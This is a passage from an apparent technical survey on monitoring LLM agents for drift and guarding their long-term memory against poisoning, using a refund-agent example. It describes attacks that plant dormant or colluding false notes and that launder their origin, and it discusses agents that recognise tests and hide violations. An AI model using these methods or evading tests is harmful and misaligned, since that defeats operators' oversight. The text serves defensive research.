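An operator can measure behaviour directly by testing the agent again. The shop sets aside some tasks that neither the agent nor its developers have seen. It copies the agent's current memory into an isolated environment, replaces the payment tool with a dummy, and runs the tasks there. Afterwards, it discards anything the agent saved, so that the tests don't change the real memory. It can also run the tasks with the memory from the day of approval. If the agent does worse only with its current memory, changes to that memory are the likely cause. If it does worse with both, the shop should look for another cause, such as a new version of the model.

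Suppose the agent paid unrequested refunds in 1% of cases at approval and now does so in 5%. The shop runs 200 tests and raises an alarm if it finds six or more violations. If *p* is the true violation rate and the tests are independent, then

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(200, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to 5

| | Unchanged agent (1%) | Drifted agent (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of violations in 200 tests | 2 | 10 |
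| Probability of an alarm | 1.6% | 93.8% |

This is a good detector for a single round of testing. But if the shop runs 200 fresh tests every day for 30 days, the probability of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.984^30, or about 38%. Over a year, a false alarm is almost certain. Raising the threshold to nine violations would cut the monthly probability to about 0.6%, but the shop would then detect the drifted agent on only 67% of days. That may be acceptable, since a second day of testing would usually catch drift that the first missed. Still, with any fixed threshold, the risk of at least one false alarm keeps growing as long as the tests continue.

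The calculation also treats the 1% rate at approval as known, but it was estimated from a sample. An agent with a true rate of 3% has about a 6% chance of producing two or fewer violations in 200 approval tests. If the shop approved such an agent based on that result, the alarm would go off on 56% of days even though nothing had changed.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

Statisticians have developed sequential tests that remain valid however often the operator looks at the results. One version keeps a running score *E*, which starts at 1. After each task, the shop multiplies the score by how much more likely the result is at a violation rate of 5% than at 1%:

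- after a violation, *E* is multiplied by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5
- after a correct result, *E* is multiplied by 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96

If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 / 0.99) = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then gives

P(*E* ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

If the alarm is set at *E* = 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even over years of testing. If the rate is 5% from the start, the score reaches 100 after an average of 110 to 150 tests, which is less than a day's testing.

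*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test that compares a changed language model with its earlier version. In two case studies, on toxic language and translation, the test detected changes using hundreds of prompts. The operator can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores changes too small to matter. The shop could similarly accept any violation rate up to 2%, and would then multiply the score by 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5 after each violation. The case studies concerned changes to the model, so they don't show how well the test detects drift that comes from memory.

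The simple score reacts slowly if drift begins late. The score shrinks while the agent behaves well, and after a month it is so small that a rise to 5% would typically take more than two weeks to trigger the alarm. The shop can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this weakens the guarantee because a false alarm will eventually occur. The threshold determines the average time before one does. With a threshold of 10,000, that average is at least 10,000 tests, or 50 days at 200 tests a day. A rise to 5% would trigger the alarm after at most about 260 tests on average.

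An alarm doesn't identify what has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting a change at an unknown time, and lists the model, the retrieval system, the tools, users' feedback and the mix of prompts among the possible sources. The judge can change too. If a language model judges whether each refund was requested, an update to that model could raise the measured rate of unrequested refunds from 1% to 5% while the agent stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses human labels in a sequential test to detect when the judge has changed.

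The shop may also want to examine a suspicious area more closely, for example by running more tests on kettle refunds after finding a bad one. Conventional statistical tests can give misleading results if the tester uses earlier results to choose the next cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses scores of the kind described above to allow such choices. The shop would then be testing the stricter claim that the violation rate is at most 1% in every category it might examine, because the limit on false alarms holds only if that is true.

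A monitor can also use similar scores to check a single task while it is under way. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method in which a second model rates the work after each step. The monitor divides the likelihood of this series of ratings among failed tasks by its likelihood among successful ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/*α*. The method needs past tasks with known outcomes, which the shop has for payments but may lack for advice.

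### Agents that recognise tests

Repeated testing assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may then conceal what they can do, and safety researchers now regard this as a practical obstacle to evaluation. If an agent recognises a share *w* of the tests and breaks no rules in those, then

measured violation rate = true rate × (1 − *w*)

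An agent with a true rate of 5% that recognises 80% of its tests would have a measured rate of 1%. The shop would conclude that nothing had changed since approval.

A test can also fail to reproduce the agent's normal behaviour even when the agent does not recognise it as a test. An invented customer has no history, so a test that uses one will not cause the agent to retrieve its notes on real customers. If the drift comes from those notes, the test will miss it.

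The shop can make tests more realistic by copying recent requests and changing the names and amounts, but the copies should still match the stored notes. It can also audit a random sample of real refunds by hand. If the audit finds many more violations than the tests do, the shop should stop relying on the tests, whatever the reason for the gap.

### A statistical model of the agent's behaviour

Instead of creating tests, a monitor can learn from the agent's ordinary work. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, describes a system that turns an agent's logs into a statistical model and uses it to estimate the probability of future failures. It works in four steps:

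1. The software observes the agent's inputs and outputs and converts them into events, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A developer defines the states in advance.
2. It counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and uses these frequencies as probabilities.
3. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of outcomes that the operator has specified, such as reaching a failed state.
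4. The results go to a dashboard, and the software can raise an alert or start an automatic response if a probability crosses a threshold.

The resulting model is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the refund agent, suppose the logs show that it looks up the order after 96% of new requests, asks the customer for details and starts again after 2%, and pays at once without checking after 2%. After looking up the order, it pays an improper refund in 0.5% of cases. If *x* is the probability that a new request ends in an improper refund, then

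*x* = 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.005 + 0.02*x*

which gives *x* ≈ 2.5%. The calculation combines several kinds of failure, and the shop can see that most of the risk comes from payments without a check.

This example uses the agent's observed choices. A model checker can also find the highest probability of an outcome over every possible way of choosing actions. For improper refunds, this is a cautious worst case. Koohestani, however, suggests using the highest probability of success to predict whether a program-repairing agent will fix a bug. That is a best case, and the real agent may do much worse if it tends to choose poor actions.

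Predictions from observed frequencies depend on past rates persisting. Suppose the refund agent has handled 10,000 requests with a violation rate of 1%, and a false note then raises the rate to 5%. After 500 more requests, the overall rate is only 1.2%. It would reach an alert threshold of 2% about 3,300 requests after the change, by which time the agent would have committed about 170 more violations. Counting only the latest 500 requests would reveal the change sooner, but the estimate would fluctuate more. Koohestani mentions learning methods for changing conditions, but describes an estimate based on observed frequencies.

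The states also have to include whatever affects the agent's next step. If they omit memory contents, the model will combine requests that retrieve a false note with requests that don't. The false note about the autumn catalogue would not affect the estimate until a customer asked about such an order. Koohestani built a proof of concept and connected it to an existing agent that repairs programs, but didn't measure how well it detects failures.

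### Comparison with example sentences

*Nautilus Compass* describes a monitor for coding agents that compares text with examples of good and bad work. The examples, called anchors, are short sentences such as "I see systemctl active and assume deploy succeeded", which describes a programmer who trusts a status message without checking the website itself. The software computes an embedding of each new prompt from the user, finds the three most similar positive anchors and the three most similar negative ones, and takes a weighted average of each group's similarities:

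drift score = average similarity to positive anchors − average similarity to negative anchors

A score below −0.032 sets off an alert, as does a close match with any single negative anchor. The wording of the anchors mattered more than the choice of embedding model. When the anchors were general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the monitor was no better than chance at separating good prompts from bad ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random good prompt above a random bad one, was 0.51. Rewriting the anchors as first-person descriptions of concrete tasks raised the AUC to 0.79.

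The best AUC, 0.92, came after the developer used the monitor's errors on the test prompts to write new anchors, so it overstates how well the monitor would do on new prompts. The abstract also reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but according to the evaluation section, the results for those prompts are still to come.

A more basic problem is that the monitor scores the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. A customer's request for a refund on a parcel gets the same score whether the agent's memory is sound or full of false notes. The monitor may detect requests that could trigger a known mistake, but it can't show whether the agent has drifted.

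It also leaves the agent to decide how to respond, since the alert goes into the agent's context. In a test of six models on 20 risky prompts each, another model rated the safety of the responses from 0 to 1. The average was 0.83 without alerts and 0.84 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.80 to 0.87. This was the only significant result among four comparisons, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

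### Tracing a change to one memory

Even after a reliable alarm, the operator must still find the cause among thousands of notes. Pan and colleagues designed DriftGuard to estimate, before the agent acts, whether a retrieved memory is about to cause harm. In their example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains the address of an attacker's payment page. Changing the memories one at a time reveals the dangerous one when reading them does not.

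DriftGuard therefore learns from paired replays. The researchers stop a recorded task just before an action and save the agent's state. They then continue the task from that point twice, once with all the retrieved memories unchanged and once with one memory neutralised, meaning that a language model has rewritten it to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping the useful facts. Both runs use the same tools, surroundings and random seed, so the researchers can attribute differences between them to the memory.

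They compare the two runs in four respects:

| Component of the memory drift score | It equals 1 if neutralising the memory |
|---|---|
| Action change | changes the agent's next tool, the details of the request or the order of its steps |
| Attack removal | turns a successful attack into a failed one |
| Violation removal | prevents a breach of policy that otherwise occurred |
| Task recovery | lets the agent complete a task that it otherwise failed |

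The researchers replay each pair three times and take a majority vote on each component. For the refund agent, neutralising the note about the autumn catalogue might stop an unapproved refund of 500 euros. The score would then be (1, 0, 1, 0) if the agent completed the customer's request either way and no attacker was involved. Unlike a comparison with the approval baseline, the score can also identify a note that was already false at approval.

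Replaying every task in this way would be too slow during live work. If an agent retrieves four memories before an action, checking that action takes 12 runs with a neutralised memory, plus the unchanged runs. Pan and colleagues instead run the replays in advance and use the results to train a small model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the four components. The model's input includes the request, the task history, the memory in question and the other retrieved memories, but not the agent's planned action or the outcome. The highest of the four predictions is used as the memory's risk, and if it exceeds a threshold, the software neutralises the memory before the agent acts.

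#### Detection results

The researchers compared this model with three leading language models that received the same information and ranked the memories by risk. Claude Opus 5, with worked examples in its prompt, performed best of the three. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each detector's threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless memories.

| Benchmark | Memories that cause drift | Found by Claude Opus 5 | Found by DriftGuard | Share of DriftGuard's flags that are correct |
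|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA (medical records) | 6.4% | 53.2% | 66.8% | 31% |
| AgentPoison (driving) | 10.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 46% |
| MPBench (six kinds of memory attack) | 4.1% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 19% |

The last column follows from the others. On MPBench, 4.12% of memories cause drift and DriftGuard finds 55.17% of them, so

precision = (0.0412 × 0.5517) / (0.0412 × 0.5517 + 0.9588 × 0.10) ≈ 0.19

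Out of 10,000 memories, 412 would cause drift. DriftGuard would find 227 of them, miss 185, and also flag 959 harmless ones. Precision would be much lower in a deployment where harmful memories are rarer. If only one memory in 1,000 caused drift and DriftGuard's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one flag in 180 would be correct.

DriftGuard also had an advantage over the general models. Pan and colleagues trained it on 80% of the recorded tasks in each benchmark and tested it on other tasks from the same benchmark, while the general models were given at most a few examples. The comparison shows that training on replays helps with familiar kinds of attack, but not how DriftGuard would perform against a new one.

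Without the history of the task, DriftGuard's score for ranking harmful memories above harmless ones on MPBench fell from 0.24 to 0.14. A note can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another, so a check when the agent saves it cannot show that it will be safe in later tasks.

#### Defence and cost

In a separate experiment, the researchers used DriftGuard to protect agents against three attacks. One added open instructions to memories, another inserted forged records of past tasks, and the third planted memories that became active only on certain topics. The table shows the results on Mem2ActBench, a test of agents that use tools and memory.

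| Attack | Attacks that succeed without defence | With A-MemGuard, the best rival | With DriftGuard | Tasks completed without defence | With DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instructions | 46.7% | 10.1% | 5.3% | 47.7% | 77.3% |
| Forged records | 48.3% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 38.3% | 75.1% |
| Dormant memories | 77.4% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 56.1% |

On STATE-Bench, which has longer tasks, DriftGuard reduced successful attacks from about 22% to 6%, but task completion rose by only five to eight percentage points.

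These results look much better than the 55% detection rate on MPBench, but they come from different benchmarks and a different threshold. On Mem2ActBench, the software rewrote any memory with a predicted risk of at least 0.033. Such a low threshold is reasonable when the rewrite is careful and keeps the useful facts. But when the researchers lowered it towards zero, the software rewrote almost every memory and task completion collapsed.

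DriftGuard added an average of 1.5 seconds to each task, compared with 6.2 seconds for A-MemGuard and 8.5 seconds for a language model that inspected the memories directly. Rewriting took about 80% of the added time. Replaying the tasks during live work would have been about 20 times slower. These figures exclude the replays needed for training, which an operator might have to repeat after changing the agent's model or tools.

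Because the replays change only one memory at a time, they do not capture the combined effect of several memories. If the refund agent has two copies of the false note, neutralising either one may change nothing, so both would appear harmless. DriftGuard still worked in the open-instruction attack, which planted three memories per task, so the trained model may detect some cases that the replays would miss. Pan and colleagues also warn that neutralising memories may not be safe in new settings or against unfamiliar attacks.

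### When to intervene

A monitor's threshold should depend on what the operator will do in response. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is correct, *L* the loss that a response would prevent and *C* the cost of responding, then responding is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a false note costs the shop 150 euros on average, and a person can check a flagged note for 2 euros. With a precision of 19%, each check prevents an average loss of about 29 euros, so the shop should check every flag. But if an hour without refunds costs 500 euros, the shop shouldn't suspend the agent over a single flag. With a precision of one in 180, each check would prevent an average loss of only 83 cents, so the shop should log the flags and check only the riskiest.

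At the MPBench rates, an agent that retrieves 2,000 memories a day would produce about 237 flags, of which 45 would be correct. A small team could not give each flag much attention and might start dismissing them.

Khan and colleagues recommend graduated responses, from slowing the agent's tool calls to pausing it, isolating it from sensitive resources and shutting it down permanently. They also suggest restricted modes that let the agent read and summarise records but not change them. The shop could combine these ideas with the version of its running daily-test score that resets to 1.

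| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One note flagged, with no sign that it has affected a payment | Log the flag and withhold the note until somebody has checked it | The monitor acts, and the customer-service team checks the note |
| The test score reaches 1,000 | Restriction: the agent prepares refunds, but a person pays them | The monitor acts, and the service manager may lift the restriction |
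| The test score reaches 10,000, or one refund above 100 euros goes out without approval | Suspension of the agent | The monitor acts, and someone outside the service team decides on a restart |
| The shop changes the model, or an investigation finds that the agent changed in a way its approval doesn't cover | Re-approval: new validation tests and a new baseline | Whoever granted the original approval |

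The thresholds reflect how much harm a mistake would do. An unchanged agent would reach a score of 1,000 at most once every five days on average, which is tolerable for a restriction that staff can lift the same morning. A single unapproved refund is enough for suspension because the payment record establishes the violation, so there is almost no risk of a false alarm.

Restriction and suspension have to be automatic because the agent could pay many more refunds while the shop looked for a manager. Restarting the agent is less urgent and requires judgement about the cause. Under Principle 7, the deployer sets the thresholds, but a company can divide the work internally. In Khan and colleagues' hospital example, clinicians approve the agent's diagnoses, the IT department is accountable for enforcing the agent's limits, and compliance officers advise on access to data.

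The people who run the agent have a reason to raise the monitor's alarm threshold when alarms keep interrupting their work. The change may be justified, since a shop that receives three false alarms a week needs a better monitor or a higher threshold. But if they can raise it on their own, the monitor is no longer independent of them. The shop could require a second person who does not depend on the agent's output to approve the change, and record the old value, the new value and the alarms that prompted it.

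## Checking information before it enters long-term memory

Under Principle 7, developers should check information before it enters long-term memory. This check, called write validation, comes earlier than monitoring, which can find a false note only after the agent has stored it. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that only 87 addressed write validation, most of them only implicitly, by filtering what the agent retrieves.

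### One note on its way into memory

Suppose a customer forwards a notice that appears to come from Brisk, a courier, to the online shop's refund agent. According to the notice, a flood damaged the parcels Brisk handled from 3 to 10 March, and the shop has approved full refunds for them. The agent proposes to save both statements as a note. A write check could examine the note as follows.

| Question | Answer for this note | What follows |
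|---|---|---|
| Who supplied it? | A customer, who may have altered or invented the notice | The note gets no more authority than a customer's email |
| What does it claim? | That a flood damaged some parcels, and that the shop approved refunds for them | The software splits the note, since one claim may be true and the other false |
| What would it authorise? | Refunds above 100 euros without a manager's approval | A customer cannot grant this, so the software rejects the claim about approval |
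| Does it conflict with stored facts? | The flood claim conflicts with nothing | The absence of a conflict doesn't make it true, so the software quarantines it |
| How long may it live? | Until customers can no longer return those parcels | The note gets an expiry date |

Quarantine means the software keeps the flood claim where the agent can't retrieve it. If Brisk confirms the flood, the software accepts the claim and stores it with its source, the dates it covers and its expiry date.

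The agent shouldn't make these decisions itself, because the email may already have misled it. Microsoft's October 2026 article on memory for business agents, *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, describes a design in which the agent may only nominate facts to store. A policy layer classifies each fact's source, scope, sensitivity and purpose, and decides whether to store it and for how long. A memory service then carries out the decision. If a fact fails the policy layer's check, the software rejects it, quarantines it or keeps it for the current session only. The article is a vendor's account of a design, so it doesn't show how often such a policy layer decides correctly.

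Some accurate information doesn't belong in long-term memory. In Microsoft's example, an engineering manager tells an agent how she likes her summaries and mentions that a project called Atlas is due on 15 December. The agent can store the preference, since she is the authority on it. But the official due date is in the project database, and is later changed to 18 November. An agent that had stored the old date would give a wrong answer, so it should look up the date each time. The refund agent should do the same for the shop's return period.

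Information from a reliable source still needs an expiry date. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing the memory of several agents, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic after somebody cancels the booking.

A check can also require more evidence when more is at stake. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a memory database that accepts entries from only five kinds of source, each with a valid digital signature, and rejects text that the model composed itself. For claims from the web, the number of independent sources the software requires depends on how hazardous the subject is and on whether the agent is going to mention the claim in passing, store it, assert it without qualification or use it for an irreversible action.

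Letting a language model judge each note, as many developers would prefer, can be unreliable even without an attacker. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested whether a model could tell which of 391 memories the agent's history supported. With Qwen as the judge, the check accepted about 90% of the 313 valid memories but also 85% of the 78 unsupported or contradicted ones. When the judge was given more of the history and a more detailed procedure, the second figure was 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

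### Documents and learned skills

A document can contain hundreds of claims, and an operator may add thousands of documents at once. Recording each document's source and limiting what its passages can authorise is more practical than verifying every sentence. A large collection offers little protection against poisoning by itself. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) cites an attack that succeeded 62% of the time with one poisoned entry in a database of 23,000. In another attack, ten poisoned records of past tasks in a store of 110 made up 48% of the records the agent retrieved.

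Agreement between documents can also mislead, because websites copy from one another. *Epistemic Guard* merges near-identical passages before it counts sources, so twenty copies of one press release count as one source.

A learned skill is a procedure, so the check has to cover what it does as well as what it states. For example, the refund agent might find that it can settle complaints faster by paying before it looks up the order. This may work for nine honest customers, and a check based on results would accept it. The shop could test the skill on difficult cases in a copy of its systems, such as an order that doesn't exist, and reject any skill that calls the payment tool before the order lookup. This test wouldn't cover every later use, since Shao and colleagues found that agents also misapplied tools that were sound for their original task.

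For this reason, the software should keep the evidence for a skill after accepting it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a system that links each part of a skill to the recorded runs that support it. If somebody deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the skill until it is repaired. The survey also describes MAPLE-Guard, a check that applies again when one agent's private memory becomes available to others, because a note that suits one agent's task may not suit theirs.

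*MemGuard* (2026), which is separate from the A-MemGuard system discussed below, stores a verifier's verdict and confidence with each experience, along with how often the agent has used it and which other records it conflicts with. These details affect whether the agent retrieves the experience later and when the software archives it. Agents using MemGuard outperformed those using the strongest earlier method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks. Filtering experiences once, when the agent saved them, accounted for only part of the gain. The tests measured task success and did not check whether agents complied with rules.

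### What a check can rest on

| Basis | What the software examines | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The wording of the note | A false note can read exactly like a true one |
| Derivation history | Links from the note to the texts behind it | A link goes missing, or leads to a trusted tool that only repeated somebody else's words |
| Origin | The channel through which the information first arrived | An attacker controls a trusted channel, or the software labels a channel wrongly |

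In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that a memory's content and derivation history are both unsafe grounds for letting it influence an action, because an attacker can change them. Louck calls this laundering and describes three forms.

Summarising a text removes the signs of where it came from. When the refund agent condenses the flood notice, the summary is in the agent's own words and may no longer link to the customer's email. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes recording the ancestry of every memory, concedes that nobody can tell such a summary from a harmless one by reading it.

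Echoing occurs when a trusted tool repeats untrusted content. If the agent sends the customer's email to the shop's translation service, the translation comes back from a trusted tool, but the customer is still the only source of its claims.

False corroboration makes one source look like several. If five messages report the same approval, a check that counts matching reports may accept the claim, even if one person wrote all five.

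### How TMA-NM works

Louck's alternative is TMA-NM, which stands for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. It attaches a label to each memory when the agent saves it, and software outside the agent enforces the labels:

1. The software labels each item by the channel on which it arrived. Items from the user or a trusted tool may support actions. The agent's own notes may only inform answers. Items from outside, such as web pages and other people's messages, have no authority to act.
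2. A new item gets the lowest label among the items it came from. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, however it reads. The same applies to the output of a tool that received untrusted input.
3. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the software checks whether an untrusted memory influenced a critical detail, such as the recipient. If so, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources, or a new authorisation from the user for that exact action and amount.
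4. The software records its decisions in a log that reveals later alterations.

For the flood notice, the two sources could be Brisk's tracking system and the shop's own warehouse records. Emails from five customers would not be enough, because none of them is a trusted source.

Louck states the weakness of other checks formally. Let the labels have the order untrusted < agent < trusted, and let *D*(*x*) be the label that a check gives to item *x*. Let *τ* be any sequence of the three kinds of laundering. The check is malleable if, for some *x* and *τ*,

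*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

That is, an attacker can raise an item's authority without anybody trustworthy agreeing to it. Louck's security condition is that no untrusted item may cause a consequential action without the confirmation or authorisation described above. He derives three results:

- **Insufficiency.** If a check relies on content, or on derivation links that laundering can change, some sequence of events violates the condition. The shortest is that the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
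- **Necessity.** If the software doesn't fix each item's origin when the agent saves it, a violation is possible.
- **Sufficiency.** If authority depends on origin, and an untrusted item can gain authority only by the guarded routes, no violation is possible.

The insufficiency result shows that content checks can fail, but not that they usually do. The necessity result applies to agents that act on their memories without asking a person first. An agent that asked a person to authorise every payment would satisfy the condition without any labels, but it would be much less useful.

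### What the machine-checked proof assumes

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how programs behave, and used a model checker to examine every state it could reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two confirming sources. With TMA-NM's rules, none of its 3,270 reachable states violates the security condition.

A real agent has far more than three memories, so Louck extended the result with the same kind of inductive argument that lets an operator carry a property forward from approval. The model checker confirmed that, from any state of the small model that satisfies the condition, every permitted step preserves it. Louck then argued by hand that this reasoning doesn't depend on the number of memories or sessions. He acknowledges that a fully mechanised proof for systems of any size remains to be done.

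The proof also takes the following for granted:

- Every origin label is correct.
- The attacker doesn't control two trusted sources, and those sources don't depend on the same upstream data.
- Nobody but the user can issue an authorisation.
- The software can tell which memories influenced the critical detail.

Correct labels are hard to guarantee for the refund agent. The people who talk to it are customers, so the shop would have to label them as outsiders and reserve the "user" label for staff. Suppose a customer types a false claim into the comment field of an order form. When the agent later looks up the order, the comment comes from the shop's own database. TMA-NM doesn't trace what happens inside a tool, so it could label the comment as trusted. But if the agent looks up an order using a number the customer provided, a strict reading of the rule on untrusted input makes the whole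 order record untrusted. The shop would have to decide which fields to trust.

The last assumption can fail when a model works out an account number or address from fragments in several untrusted memories. Louck notes that his software can follow these fragments through tool calls but not through the model's reasoning.

### Tests of TMA-NM

Louck compared five approaches on eight models from six vendors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The last column of the table covers legitimate actions that relied on a single untrusted source. TMA-NM requires the user to confirm these actions.

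| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated actions carried out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content check | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation history | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

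TMA-NM blocked all 192 attempts of each kind. With that many trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%.

Changing the threshold alone would not have fixed the content check. In a separate test on three models, a language model scored each memory for malice, and Louck varied the score at which the software would block it. The strictest setting stopped every attack but also every legitimate action. The strictest setting that allowed every legitimate action let through 26% of the laundered attacks.

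Louck also reproduced four published attacks. Without a defence, they succeeded in 38% of runs, compared with 12% under a content check, 20% under a check of derivation history and none of 1,152 under TMA-NM. The largest difference was for an attack that plants a dormant instruction to send data to an outsider. It succeeded in 78% of runs without a defence, and checking derivation history didn't reduce this. When he connected TMA-NM to Mem0, a widely used memory product that rewrites what it stores, the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero in 96 runs.

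These results show that the software enforces its rules, but they don't test the assumptions behind those rules. Louck built the comparison systems as simple versions of each approach, and his test software assigned the origin labels. In the one test where he let the attacker control trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time once two independent sources were compromised. Requiring three sources stopped these attacks, but a small shop might not have three sources to consult. When there are too few sources, the user has to confirm the action, and Louck hasn't measured how often this would happen in practice.

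TMA-NM also does not protect the agent's answers. If a customer asks whether Brisk parcels qualify for a refund, the agent may still repeat the false approval, and TMA-NM would block only a payment based on it.

### Notes that become harmful later

A check that examines each note separately has a weakness of its own. Suppose the refund agent saves these notes on different days:

- Damaged parcels go through the fast track.
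- Fast-track refunds don't need a separate request.
- Brisk reports damage automatically.

Each note sounds like ordinary shop procedure, but together they could lead the agent to refund every damaged Brisk parcel without a request. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks made when a note is saved tend to miss such combinations, as well as dormant notes that affect the agent only in a particular situation.

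They wrote 1,227 test cases and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often the poisoned memory led to the answer or action the attacker wanted.

| Defence | One harmful note | Several notes, harmful together | One dormant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Check for consistency before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| A language model judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
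| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Checks before writing and at retrieval combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented 89% of the harm from single notes, 56% from combinations of notes and 64% from dormant notes. Preferring reliable sources at retrieval worked well only against combinations, which need several notes to reach the context together. Combining the checks gave the best results.

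To find out how the notes caused harm, the researchers removed them from the context and reran the task. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the agent's response after removing one note or the other, and let Δ₁₂ be the change after removing both. The interaction between them is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

If the harm requires both notes, removing either one prevents it. The changes from removing the first note (Δ₁), the second (Δ₂) and both (Δ₁₂) are then all 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Ω = 1. If the notes are two copies of the same lie, removing only one changes nothing, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ are 0 while Δ₁₂ is 1, and Ω = −1. Ω averaged 0.18 in the tests with combinations of notes, which supports the researchers' claim that the notes acted together. Removing all the planted notes corrected 89% of the harmful responses.

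MemPoison argues strongly against relying on the wording of individual notes, but its case against rules about authority is weaker. One of its dormant notes tells the agent to send a copy of a monthly report to an outside address. The note has no effect until the end of the month, but a rule that no email may add a recipient would reject it on the first day because the instruction is already there. TMA-NM would let the agent keep the note but stop it from sending the report. Combinations of notes are more difficult because of the gap Louck acknowledges, where the model pieces together a conclusion from fragments.

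### Checks at retrieval and before action

The usual reply to Gao and colleagues is to check memories again when the agent retrieves them, and once more before it acts. These later checks can take into account the agent's task and which notes it will use together. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) describes a check that runs just before memories enter the prompt and removes those that are out of date or belong to another task or user. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for signs of a coordinated attack in the metadata of the retrieved entries, since the text of each entry may look harmless. DriftGuard, the detector trained on paired replays, also works at this stage.

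#### A-MemGuard

When an agent retrieves several memories for a request, *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write out a separate line of reasoning from each. The software removes any memory whose reasoning differs too much from the rest and stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson. Before the agent acts, the software compares its plan with these lessons and makes the agent revise the plan if it resembles one of them.

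Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced successful attacks by more than 95% in their main tests and by more than 60% when the agent itself had saved the false memory. They assume that most memories are sound. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) found that A-MemGuard fails when false entries that agree with each other outnumber the true ones, because the falsehood then becomes the consensus. A-MemGuard also has nothing to compare when the agent retrieves only one record, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in that case.

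Most of the stored notes can also be wrong without an attack. If the shop shortens its return period, one new note will conflict with ten old ones, and a consensus check could remove the correct note. To prevent this, software would have to mark the old notes as superseded before the check runs.

#### SMSR

Sharma's system, Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR), has two parts. In the first, a trusted server uses a secret key to sign each note the agent saves, and the agent later ignores any note without a valid signature. Signing stopped every attack in which somebody wrote directly to the database. Without it, those attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Signing would not stop the flood notice, because the agent itself would save that note and the server would sign it.

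The second part limits the influence of signed notes by sampling. The software retrieves 20 notes, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It repeats this five times. Another model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the agent returns an answer with the most common verdict. If one of the 20 notes is false, a sample contains it with probability 5/20 = 0.25. The false note can win only if it appears in at least three of the five samples, so

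P(malicious answer) ≤ Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.25^*i* × 0.75^(5 − *i*), summed over *i* from 3 to 5, ≈ 10.4%

Sharma measured a rate of 8.0% in 450 trials. The bound rises to 40% with two false notes and 68% with three. Keeping it below 10% would mean retrieving 39 notes with two false notes and 57 with three. In a more realistic test, where the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent saved the false note, SMSR reduced successful attacks from 65% to 5%.

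The sampling treats true and false notes alike. If only one of the 20 notes contains the correct answer, and the model doesn't already know it, that answer also wins only about 10% of the time, so the method suits facts that several notes support. The judge is also a problem, because a shop would seldom have a reference answer that lets a model label a reply about refunds as malicious.

Sharma also tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which compared an answer based on memory with one based only on the model's own knowledge. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials. He calls the two defences comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but comparing the rates directly favours the A-MemGuard version (*p* ≈ 0.01, if the trials are independent). SMSR's advantage is its mathematical bound, which holds only while the number of false notes stays within the assumed limit.

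### What the defences cost

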